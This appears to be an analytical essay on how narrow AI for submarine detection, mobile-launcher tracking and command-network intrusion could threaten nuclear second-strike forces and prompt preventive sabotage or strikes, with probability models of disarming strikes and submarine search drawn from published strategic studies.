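# Narrow AI, Nuclear Second-Strike Forces and Preventive Attack

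## Second-strike forces and the fear of losing them

A second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after suffering a nuclear attack. Nuclear powers protect it by hiding some of their weapons, hardening others, building more than an enemy could easily destroy, and keeping open the communications leaders use to order a launch. Artificial intelligence might weaken several of these protections. Software might pick out the sound of a submarine from ocean noise, track missile trucks across satellite images, or help intruders break into the networks that carry launch orders. A state that expected to lose its deterrent this way would have a motive to stop a rival's AI project, by sabotage or by force. The strength of that motive depends on what the deterrent does for the state and which weapons it includes.

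### Why the ability to retaliate deters

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that an action would bring it more harm than benefit. In the case of nuclear attack, the harm comes from retaliation. If the victim can still devastate the attacker with its surviving weapons, striking first is suicidal, however many warheads the attacker has. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained this logic in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, and it has long had official standing. In 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed to define strategic stability as a situation in which no country has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons (Trenin, 2019, *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*).

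The threat of retaliation also limits what a strong state can extract from a weaker one short of war. Winter-Levy drew on the Cold War theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who held that contests between nuclear powers depend more on resolve than on strength. The side that cares more about the outcome will run a higher risk of escalation. His example was Russia, whose economy he put at about a fifteenth the size of America's. Washington still has little leverage over Moscow on matters such as territory or the survival of the regime, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war over them. A state that lost its ability to strike back would lose this protection. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that a power able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage even if it never fired a nuclear weapon.

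Survivability is the likelihood that enough nuclear weapons, and the means to order their use, outlast an attack. Nobody has fixed how much is enough. As late as 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s, against several thousand American warheads, and Beijing described its forces as the minimum that national security required. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has never said how large that minimum is. Sceptics citing work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that Cold War second-strike forces may have been more vulnerable than most people thought, according to an explainer from the think tank Defense Priorities.

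### How nuclear forces survive

Silos are hardened underground shafts, each holding one missile. Commercial satellites photograph them, so they rely on strength and numbers rather than secrecy. According to Pimpale, destroying one takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon, and silo missiles have the fastest reaction time and the communications hardest to disrupt. However, an attacker can plan a strike on them years ahead. A single incoming missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten as many as ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure to fire before the warheads arrive. The usual remedy is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands. China appears to be preparing for this. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) cites the Pentagon as reporting that Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental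 ballistic missile (ICBM) within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.

China has also added targets by building 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020, spaced roughly three kilometres apart. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though they caution that it could have happened unseen. An attacker who cannot tell full silos from empty ones has to aim at all of them.

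Bombers can leave their bases when a crisis begins, but on the ground they are soft targets in known places. Russia may keep about 200 weapons ready for its bombers, all at two bases.

A missile submarine, or SSBN, is nuclear-powered, carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying hidden. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters have to rely mainly on sound, and builders have spent decades making these submarines quiet. Hiding a force in a few submarines also concentrates it. Winter-Levy noted that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, enough for a single surviving boat to deny an attacker any meaningful victory. Ordinary loads are smaller and vary widely. Based on Kristensen and Korda's missile and warhead counts, an American boat with a full set of 20 missiles carries about 80 to 100 warheads, a British boat on patrol about 40 and a Chinese boat 12.

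Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry, raise and fire a ballistic missile. Their crews hide them in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and scatter them in a crisis. An attacker who knew where a launcher was could destroy it easily, so its survival depends on the attacker not knowing its current location. Kristensen and colleagues judge that because China has launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, even a large nuclear adversary could not prevent it from retaliating with at least some missiles.

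All of this hardware is useless without an order. Nuclear command and control, or NC3, comprises the people, sensors, computers and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order nuclear use. China depends on it heavily because it stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. In a crisis, special units would have to release the warheads, move them by road or rail and fit them to the missiles. Meanwhile, the forces would move through a six-stage alert sequence that ends with a preparatory order and then a formal launch order from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Storing warheads this way is safe as long as a crisis gives warning, but it becomes dangerous if an attacker can interrupt these steps early.

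States therefore treat threats to their command systems as threats to the deterrent. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) described a conventional war in which the United States might strike Russian early-warning radars to protect its own satellites, since those radars also track objects in space. Moscow might then mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces, despite its pledge never to use them first.

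### Which states depend on which forces

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The split of Russia's ICBMs between silos and trucks comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Official data have grown scarcer since New START expired in February 2026. It was the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their forces to each other.

| | United States | Russia | China |
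|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 400 | 126 | 343, many perhaps empty |
| Mobile ICBM launchers | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |

China also fields some 300 launchers for the DF-26, a mobile missile of intermediate range; perhaps a third of them have a nuclear role.

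The United States relies most on its submarines. Of its roughly 1,670 strategic warheads on missiles and at bomber bases, about 970 are on submarines, 400 are in silos and 300 are at the bomber bases. Two of the 14 submarines are usually unavailable because of long overhauls, and one or two more may be in shorter maintenance.

Russia deploys more warheads on ICBMs (about 892) than on submarines (about 704), and most of the ICBMs are carried on trucks. The count of 198 mobile missiles looks fairly firm, since the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) gives the same number. It lists only 112 missiles in silos, however, because it judges that the silos of Russia's oldest heavy missiles are now empty.

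China relies even more heavily on mobile launchers. Of the 601 warheads that Kristensen and Korda assign to particular Chinese weapons, 288 are for truck-borne missiles, counting the DF-26, 221 are for missiles in silos, and 72 are for submarines. A rival that found and destroyed every Chinese missile submarine would therefore eliminate about an eighth of these warheads.

Britain, by contrast, assigns all its operational warheads to four submarines, one of which is normally on patrol. France also has four submarines, which account for 240 of its 290 warheads. The rest are for aircraft.

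Because of these differences, the same software would threaten some states much more than others. As Pimpale notes, the United States, Britain and France have no mobile land-based missiles. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has none because the public would not have accepted nuclear missiles being driven through its cities. A system that reliably tracked missile trucks would put at risk a large part of the Russian and Chinese deterrents but no part of the three Western ones, so Moscow and Beijing could not restore the balance by building the same system. Reliable submarine detection would threaten Britain most, because it has no other nuclear forces, and then France. The United States would lose its largest and best-hidden force but keep 400 silos and its bombers. American analysts who reason from what Washington would find intolerable may therefore misjudge what would alarm Beijing.

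### Three routes to disarming a rival

Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguish three ways in which a state could undo a rival's second strike.

- It could destroy the weapons. Strategists call the complete version a "splendid first strike", and it requires the location of every submarine and mobile launcher as well as every silo. In the usual vocabulary it is the extreme case of counterforce, meaning attack on an opponent's nuclear forces as opposed to its cities.
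- It could disable the command networks, so that surviving crews never receive a valid order.
- It could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim still manages to launch.

An attacker could combine these methods. Defences could stop some of the warheads that the opening strike missed, and cutting off the victim's commanders for an hour would give the attacker another hour to search. Pimpale argues that an attacker must meet several conditions at the same time: find submarines and launchers, destroy silos, intercept the remaining warheads, beat launch on warning, and overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral revulsion that has helped to keep leaders from using these weapons.

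Pimpale and Winter-Levy disagree about what has kept second-strike forces safe. Pimpale thinks that every condition for defeating them has been physically attainable but too expensive. An AI lead could change that by making engineering cheap, perhaps by the mid-2030s, so that the leader could afford satellites, drones and interceptors in quantities that nobody can pay for today. Winter-Levy, discussing submarines, gives most weight to the physics of the sea and expects the hunted side to respond with decoys, jamming and defences of its own. If he is right, better software and more money would not overcome the physical limits.

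### Narrow AI, preventive action and sabotage

A narrow AI system is built for one task or family of tasks, such as classifying sonar signals or recognising launchers in radar images. Much of the writing on AI and deterrence is about broader systems. Pimpale's argument depends on AI that can do most of the intellectual work of an aerospace industry, and Winter-Levy set aside the possibility that a very advanced system might invent detection methods nobody can now foresee. Narrow systems fit Winter-Levy's other, more continuous scenario, in which machine learning merges data from many existing sensors and finds signatures that human analysts miss. A rival who wants to interfere with a narrow tool can target its particular sensors, data and operators, whereas general AI research is a much larger target with many civilian uses.

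A state that fears a disarming strike against its nuclear forces might attack first, targeting its rival's AI programme or the sensors that feed it. This preventive attack is the one at issue here, as distinct from the disarming strike itself, which the owner of a successful detection system might launch.

Sabotaging or attacking a rival's AI project to protect second-strike forces would normally be preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a threat that is still developing. For example, a state might wreck a sonar-processing project years before it could guide a weapon. If the state instead hits the finished system because it believes the rival will launch missiles within hours, it acts pre-emptively, in answer to an attack thought to be imminent. Writers on nuclear strategy often blur the two terms, and Pimpale calls a first strike "preemptive" whether or not the victim was about to attack.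 The distinction matters because a preventive attacker has time for alternatives, such as building more launchers or negotiating.

Sabotage includes corrupting training data, tampering with components and disrupting computing, and it may leave the victim unsure who was responsible or whether sabotage occurred at all. Open strikes use missiles, bombs or raids, and the victim will usually know whom to blame. Pimpale ranks interference with supply chains, data and training runs among the less extreme options and expects direct attacks on data centres or researchers to start wars. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states disable any rival's AI project that threatens to give that rival dominance, would make such interference a standing policy.

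The question is whether AI for finding submarines, tracking mobile missiles or penetrating nuclear command networks is more likely than any other narrow AI capability to provoke a rival into sabotage or strikes. This is separate from whether these systems would make a disarming strike possible, because a rival might act before they work, or might not act even if they do.

A state needs more confidence to attack its rival's nuclear forces than the rival needs to fear an attack. Lalwani doubted that an American president would accept an AI system's claim to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. A fair chance that the claim was true, or soon would be, might be enough to frighten a Chinese leader. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains how much risk states will accept in bringing AI into the nuclear domain partly by their beliefs about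 technical progress, as well as by the progress itself. Pimpale expects that, well before anyone completes the hardware, such beliefs will lead to larger arsenals, shorter decision times, heavier reliance on launch on warning, and attempts to target the rival's AI and semiconductor industries. Only the last of these is preventive action against AI, so a frightened state has other options.

A threatened state may also refrain from violence because it does not know of the capability, trusts its remaining forces, or thinks an attack would start the war it fears. Winter-Levy recalled that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union did not go to war over this tracking.

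## Estimating whether a disarming strike could succeed

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to hit all of its retaliatory weapons at nearly the same time, because crews that survive the first explosions may fire. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy compared the submarine part of this task to finding every needle in a haystack at the same moment. During the Cold War, the US Navy followed some Soviet submarines some of the time, which is far short of what a disarming strike would require.

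### Five steps for every weapon

For each hidden weapon, the attacker must complete a chain of five steps:

1. Detect something that might be the weapon, such as a faint sound or a truck-sized object in a radar image.
2. Identify it correctly, telling a launcher from a fuel tanker or a decoy.
3. Keep track of it as it moves.
4. Strike in time, before it leaves the spot or fires.
5. Destroy it.

Failure at any step saves the weapon, so the attacker's overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. If each of the five steps works 95% of the time, the whole chain works only 77% of the time. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each step must work about 99% of the time. Software that greatly improves identification therefore achieves little if the missiles still arrive after the launcher has gone. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost seven kilometres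 during a ten-minute missile flight.

At the last step the attacker can compensate for unreliable weapons by firing several. If each of *k* warheads has an independent chance *s* of destroying a target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Two warheads with a 90% chance each give 99%, and three give 99.9%. None of them helps if the attacker has the wrong location. If *L* is the chance that the location is still right when the warheads arrive, the chance of destroying the weapon is

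*p* = *L* × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ]

and no number of warheads can raise it above *L*. Detection software matters so much against submarines and mobile launchers because *L* is the limit there. Silos cannot move, so for them *L* is practically 1.

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, doubt that conventional weapons alone could carry out a successful disarming strike, partly because a nuclear weapon's wider destructive radius allows for some movement by the target since it was last sighted. They compare the most powerful American conventional bomb, equivalent to three to five tons of TNT, with the least powerful American nuclear weapon, at roughly 300 tons.

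### Expected survivors and the chance of none

If the defender has *n* weapons and the attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each, an average of *n*(1 − *p*) will survive. If the outcomes are also independent, the chance that none survives is *p*ⁿ.

If a defender has 5 submarines at sea and 50 dispersed mobile launchers, *n* is 55. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each one would leave 2.75 survivors on average and have only about a 6% chance of leaving none. For a 90% chance of leaving none, the attacker needs a *p* of about 0.998, or one failure in roughly 500 attempts.

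| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 2.75 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 58% |
| 0.998 | 0.11 | 90% |

The number of targets matters as much as the attacker's skill. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a secret 1983 US government study that found the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. A 90% chance of destroying them all would have required a failure rate of no more than about one in 13,000 per silo. This is why Lieber and Press warn that cutting nuclear arsenals can make the remaining weapons easier to destroy.

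Real forces contain different types of weapons, and the attacker will do better against some than others. The average number of survivors is then the sum of each weapon's chance of surviving, and the chance that none survive is the product of each weapon's separate chance of being destroyed. Survivors also carry different numbers of warheads. If the attacker in the example has a 95% chance of destroying each weapon, an average of 0.25 submarines and 2.5 launchers survive. If each submarine carries 12 warheads, as a Chinese one does, and each launcher carries one, the few submarines account for an average of 3 surviving warheads and the launchers for 2.5.

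The 6% figure also depends on whether the attacker knows which weapons it has lost track of. Suppose tracking is its only weakness, it tracks each of the 55 weapons 95% of the time, and it always knows when it has lost one. It would then have all 55 in view about 6% of the time, or almost an hour and a half a day, and could wait for such a moment to strike. Waiting would not help with errors the attacker doesn't notice, such as mistaking a decoy for a submarine.

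### Shared failures and shared breakthroughs

The assumption that outcomes for different targets are independent is doubtful for AI systems. The same software might classify every sonar contact, the same satellites might watch every launcher, and all the defender's crews might learn the same trick for evading detection. The attacker would then tend to succeed or fail against many targets at once.

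In an extreme case, a single new detection method has a 95% chance of working against every weapon and a 5% chance of working against none. Each weapon still faces a 95% chance of destruction, and the average number of survivors is still 2.75, but the chance that none survives rises from 6% to 95%. In the other 5% of cases, all 55 weapons survive and the attacker has started a nuclear war against an intact opponent. A shared breakthrough can therefore make a perfect strike far more likely than a formula that assumes independence suggests, while making failure much worse.

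A shared failure can also spoil a strike that looks nearly certain to succeed. Suppose the attacker has reached *p* = 0.998 against each weapon, but there is a 10% chance that the defender has secretly found a way to fool the classifier, which would cut *p* to 0.5. The chance of leaving no survivors falls from 90% to about 81%. If the classifier is fooled, 27 or 28 weapons survive on average.

Testing would not easily remove this doubt. The attacker would need about 1,500 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its system fails less than once in 500 attempts. It could practise detection on a rival's peacetime patrols, but it could not rehearse the attack or observe countermeasures the rival was saving for war.

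### Lieber and Press's models and their critics

The best-known public estimates of a disarming strike come from Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, and the first had little to do with AI. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, meaning the ability to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. They modelled an attack on Russia because it was the hardest case, with 2,890 American nuclear weapons sent against 799 targets, or between three and four for each. Cold War analysts had used the same kind of model to show that neither superpower could disarm the other. Lieber and Press attributed the different result to more accurate American weapons and a smaller Russian force.

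Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, objected that Lieber and Press's argument relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's nuclear force. Lieber and Press had pointed out that Russia had 58% fewer ICBMs and 80% fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. These figures show a decline, but the number of weapons that would survive an attack depends on where the remaining ones are and how quickly they can be launched.

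In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School argued that the model's assumptions decided its outcome. In the modelled attack, Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers were crowded onto a few runways and its mobile missiles were in garrison. The United States had prepared its entire force without Russia noticing, and Russia fired nothing before the first warheads landed. If Russia had the same advantages, Wirtz wrote, the model would show Russian primacy, with only the American submarines at sea surviving. He added that the plan did not target Russian command posts, which might give officers time to organise a ragged retaliation.

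Lieber and Press replied that they had varied the reliability and accuracy of the American weapons and reported the results. Those tests address how well the weapons work, but Wirtz's main complaint was about warning and readiness. The two sides disagreed less about readiness than they seemed to, since the original article had conceded that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail.

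In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) used geospatial analysis and unclassified models to make the broader argument that technology is making both hardening and concealment less effective. In their summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they put the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% by 2017.

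An attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would have left 182 intact in 1985 and would leave 20 at the newer figure. With three warheads each, an average of 0.2 silos would survive, and there would be an 82% chance of destroying them all, if warhead failures were independent and no missiles were launched from the silos first. At three warheads per silo, an attack on China's 343 silos would take 1,029 warheads, slightly more than the United States keeps on its submarines.

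The brief gives no comparable kill probability for hidden forces. It notes that American-led forces had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, and argues that better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing have since made hiding harder. It also acknowledges that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. AI for finding hidden weapons would therefore have the least effect on the part of the case that has firm numbers.

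The 2006 description of China's arsenal is also out of date. Tom Sauer, another contributor to the exchange of letters, put the arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons, about 30 of which could reach another continent. China's stockpile is now about five to eight times as large. Lieber and Press had warned that American counterforce improvements might drive China to build more weapons. The growth is consistent with their warning, but it does not prove that China expanded its arsenal because it feared a disarming strike. Lieber and Press have since acknowledged that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given time and motivation.

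### How alert level changes the problem

Wirtz's objection applies to any estimate, because the number of weapons the attacker must search for depends on when it attacks. Pimpale points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison, most of their submarines in port and their bombers at airfields. Only the few submarines at sea have unknown positions.

On an ordinary day, the defender with 5 submarines and 50 launchers might have 2 submarines on patrol and everything else at known bases. The attacker would then have to find 2 targets instead of 55. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each submarine, its chance of destroying both would be about 90%. Against the dispersed force, the same confidence required a 99.8% chance for each target. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons at their bases, but these are soft and stationary, and it could assign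 several warheads to each.

If the defender sends 10 of its launchers into the countryside, the attacker faces 12 hidden targets, and its chance of destroying all of them, at 95% each, drops to 54%. Wirtz was referring to small steps like this when he wrote that modest, unprovocative measures could greatly increase a state's ability to retaliate.

A system that tracks moving launchers adds little to a surprise attack in peacetime, when the launchers are parked, but it becomes essential once a crisis has scattered them. A system that finds submarines is useful in both cases, and in peacetime it may be the only capability the attacker still lacks.

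A disarming strike's success also depends on speed. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

Wirtz doubted that anyone would exploit this weakness, because leaders have no reason to take such a gamble in quiet times, and in a crisis, when they might, both sides will probably raise their alert levels and remove the opportunity. Lieber and Press answered that great powers do not normally leave their forces open to surprise attack, and that Russia, which suffered one in June 1941, was especially unlikely to. They also warned that dispersal works only if crews know how to hide. Russian submarines at the time rarely went on patrol, and their crews were losing the skills to evade pursuit.

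Wirtz's reasoning is persuasive about a bolt from the blue, but it assumes that the defender notices the crisis and has time to act. A state that relied on this reasoning would also have to send out its launchers in every serious dispute, which the opponent might read as preparation to attack.

### How many surviving warheads deter

The formulas give the odds of a perfect strike, but an attacker might accept an imperfect one. In Lantis and colleagues, Sauer argued that one accurate and invulnerable nuclear weapon is enough to deter, because he could hardly imagine a stake for which the United States would accept the certain loss of a major city. Wirtz went further, arguing that even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter all but the most reckless leaders. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* places this view at the optimistic end of a range of views,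 the end which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

Lieber and Press disputed this with historical examples. Germany, Russia and Britain took risks in 1914 that ended in losses far greater than the loss of a city, and Germany and Japan also gambled in the Second World War. In the 1950s the United States planned an all-out nuclear attack on the communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe appeared imminent, although American leaders were never certain of escaping retaliation. They changed the plan only after concluding that surviving Soviet weapons would probably destroy several American cities.

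The world wars are weak evidence here because the leaders of 1914 did not know how great the losses would be, while a leader considering a nuclear strike can picture losing a particular city within the hour. The example from the 1950s is closer, but it concerns a response to an expected invasion. A government that believes it is about to lose a major war may accept risks it would never take in peacetime, so deterrence probably requires more warheads in wartime.

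The number of surviving weapons an attacker will accept affects how reliable its technology must be. Against the 55 dispersed weapons, an attacker that can tolerate no survivors needs *p* of about 0.998 for 90% confidence, or one failure in 500 attempts. If it will accept up to two survivors, it needs only about 0.98 for the same confidence, or one failure in 50. This holds only if the two survivors are launchers with a single warhead, since one surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

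Missile defence could further raise the number of surviving warheads an attacker could tolerate. Pimpale estimates that the American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing four at each incoming warhead would stop it about 96% of the time if their failures were independent, and 44 interceptors would cover 11 warheads. That might be enough against a handful of surviving launchers, but a single fully loaded Chinese submarine would carry more than 11 warheads.

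Millions of people could die if these calculations prove wrong. Wirtz cited an estimate that 100 Soviet one-megaton warheads, aimed to kill as many Americans as possible, would have caused 25 to 66 million prompt deaths.

### Why a defender may take fright first

The formulas also show that a defender has reason to fear a disarming strike at a much lower *p* than an attacker needs to be confident of success. A defender who wants 95% confidence that at least five of the 55 weapons will survive loses it once *p* rises above about 0.84. The attacker does not reach 90% confidence of destroying all 55 until *p* reaches 0.998. Between these values, the defender has good reason to worry even though the attacker still has good reason to hold back.

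Secrecy widens this gap. Neither side knows the true value of *p*, and caution pushes their estimates in opposite directions. The attacker has to allow for undiscovered decoys and failures, while the defender has to allow for undiscovered sensors. A defender that saw even a one-in-five chance that its rival had reached 0.998 would estimate an 18% chance that a strike would destroy its entire force, however poor the rival's system actually was.

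Russia's response to the 2006 article suggests how a worried defender first reacts. According to Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, Russian commentators quickly dismissed the argument as illogical and methodologically questionable, then speculated about why someone had published it. Lieber and Press reported that officials were more anxious. President Putin had promised higher defence spending, other officials called for faster production of new ICBMs, and the defence minister suggested leaving the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Sauer thought that neither Moscow nor Beijing felt directly threatened, because neither saw the United States as expansionist.

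A defender may also fear political pressure more than an actual strike. Jeffrey Lantis, writing in the same exchange as Sauer, doubted that primacy brings much leverage, since American superiority had neither slowed China's military modernisation nor restrained Putin. Lieber and Press argued in reply that American nuclear superiority helped to force Soviet retreats in the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. They also cite Soviet accounts suggesting that Moscow sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to escape that superiority. In that case, a state that doubted its deterrent moved weapons closer to its rival instead of attacking the rival's forces, and the move still brought both countries to the edge of nuclear war.

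## How AI could help find missile submarines

Hunters find missile submarines mainly by sound, and since machine learning is good at sorting sounds, sonar is the obvious place to apply it.

Stefanick (2025), a Brookings Institution fellow who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that new sensors and software will help the side hiding its submarines more than the side hunting them. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies, calls these submarines nearly invulnerable today. Other writers expect ocean transparency, a condition in which navies can reliably find and follow submarines at sea, as early as the 2030s.

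### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller without emitting sound that would reveal the listener. A single array of hydrophones shows the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the listener has to manoeuvre or combine bearings from several arrays to locate the submarine.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes almost no noise. However, the submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sender can detect the echo, which gives them time to move away.

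As submarines have become quieter, the range at which passive sonar can detect them has steadily shrunk. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally run into each other, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

Range also depends heavily on the target's speed and on sea conditions. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study that calculated how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. Against a slow submarine, a large seabed array had a range of 5 to 63 kilometres, and an array towed behind a ship had a range of 1 to 6. Against a fast submarine, the seabed array's range was 50 to 90 kilometres. The Americans would need 25 seabed arrays to cover the strait at the shortest seabed-array range and two at the longest. The figures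 come from a model of how sound travels, not from trials with real submarines.

Background noise in the deep central South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can make a signal 100 to 1,000 times (20 to 30 decibels) stronger or weaker. Stefanick points out that such variations can affect detection range more than decades of making submarines quieter have. Shipping noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, has been growing about tenfold every decade.

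Warmer water also changes the paths that sound takes. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it covers. Warming makes submarines in those waters harder to detect, and better software would have to make up for the lost range before it produced any net gain.

Because of this variation, a machine-learning classifier trained on recordings from one season or sea may do badly in another. Stefanick knows of no comprehensive analysis of how well neural networks perform when conditions change.

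### False alarms and tracks

Sonar software repeatedly tests incoming data to decide whether it contains a submarine or only noise. It can miss a submarine that is there or report one that is not. Operators can make the test more sensitive to catch fainter submarines, but they will then get more false alarms.

Submarines are rare, but a sensor searching a large area may run millions of these tests every hour. Software that runs a million tests an hour and raises a false alarm only once in a million would still report an average of 24 nonexistent submarines a day. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error for a signal of a given strength, but it cannot recover information that never reached the hydrophones. Longer arrays and longer listening times collect more of the signal, but the gains are limited because sound loses its regular pattern as it travels through a changing ocean.

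Even a correct detection goes out of date quickly. A submarine moving at 8 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 29,000 square kilometres twelve hours after being detected, and about 116,000 square kilometres after a day. An attacker planning a disarming strike therefore needs a track, meaning a continuous estimate of where the submarine is.

Tracking software builds tracks by linking successive contacts that could have come from one moving vessel. With enough false alarms, it will also link unrelated contacts, producing false tracks that are indistinguishable from real ones in the data. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become dense enough. More AI would not fix this unless it reduced the false alarms or drew on better sensors.

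Combining the raw data from many sensors before deciding whether any of them has detected something can improve detection. A faint sound that means little at one hydrophone may stand out when several pick it up. Machine learning is well suited to this, but the sensors have to send far more data to a central computer, and an opponent can jam or cut the links that carry it.

### How long a search takes

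Suppose a hunter knows that a submarine is somewhere in an area *A*, but not where. The hunter detects anything inside a strip of width *w* as it moves at speed *v*. In a short time Δ*t* it covers a fraction *wv*Δ*t*/*A* of the area, and that is its chance of finding the submarine in that time. Because the submarine also moves, it may wander into water the hunter has already checked, so each new stretch of searching has the same chance of success as the last. The chance of missing the submarine shrinks by the same proportion in every interval. After a total time *t*, the chance of having found it is

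*P* = 1 − exp(−*wvt*/*A*)

Once the hunter has swept an area equal to *A*, it has a 63% chance of having found the submarine. It needs about three times as long to reach 95% and 4.6 times as long to reach 99%, and the chance never reaches 100%.

Stefanick applies this reasoning to a case based on Russian and Chinese patrol areas, which he estimates at roughly 3 million square kilometres each. Ten American attack submarines search for five missile submarines. Each attack submarine travels at 10 kilometres an hour to stay quiet and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, giving a sweep width of 20 kilometres. Each missile submarine stays within its own fifth of the area. The Americans know the boundaries and search each fifth with two attack submarines.

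The two hunters together sweep 9,600 square kilometres a day, so they need about 63 days to cover their 600,000. If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would have found all five by then. If they move, the formula gives these results:

| Days of searching | Chance of finding a particular submarine | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 0.007% |
| 30 | 38% | 0.8% |
| 60 | 62% | 9% |
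| 120 | 85% | 45% |
| 187 | 95% | 77% |

Stefanick rounds the last period to about 180 days and the chance of finding all five in 60 days to about 10%. After 60 days, an average of 1.9 of the five submarines would still be hidden. If they were Chinese submarines with 12 warheads each, about 23 warheads would still be hidden.

Most of his assumptions favour the hunters. He assumes they never miss a submarine within range, never have a false alarm and face no opposition. In reality the defender would search for the hunters too, and the same mathematics would apply. If the defender finds hunters at a rate *b* and the hunters find missile submarines at a rate *a*, the chance that the defender finds a hunter before the hunter finds a submarine is *b*/(*a* + *b*). A defender that searches three times as effectively as the hunters will succeed first 75% of the time, and it can improve its odds by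 adding sensors.

The case is difficult for the hunters in one respect, because they know the patrol regions but start with no other tip-offs from satellites, seabed arrays or spies.

### Where AI could speed up the search

In a crisis, an attacker is unlikely to have six months to search. Stefanick's hunters would have to sweep about 19 times as fast to have a 95% chance of finding each submarine in ten days instead of 187. Even then, they would have only a 77% chance of finding all five. To raise that to 90%, they would have to sweep about 24 times as fast as they originally did.

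The table shows what a 19-fold improvement would mean if it came from one source alone.

| What changes | Stefanick's case | Needed for 95% each in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attack submarines | 10 | 187 |
| Search speed | 10 km/h | 187 km/h |
| Detection range on each side | 10 km | 187 km |
| Area to search for each missile submarine | 600,000 km² | 32,000 km² |

The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, and no submarine travels at 187 kilometres an hour. Software can do little about speed, because a submarine searching at higher speed makes more noise and hears less.

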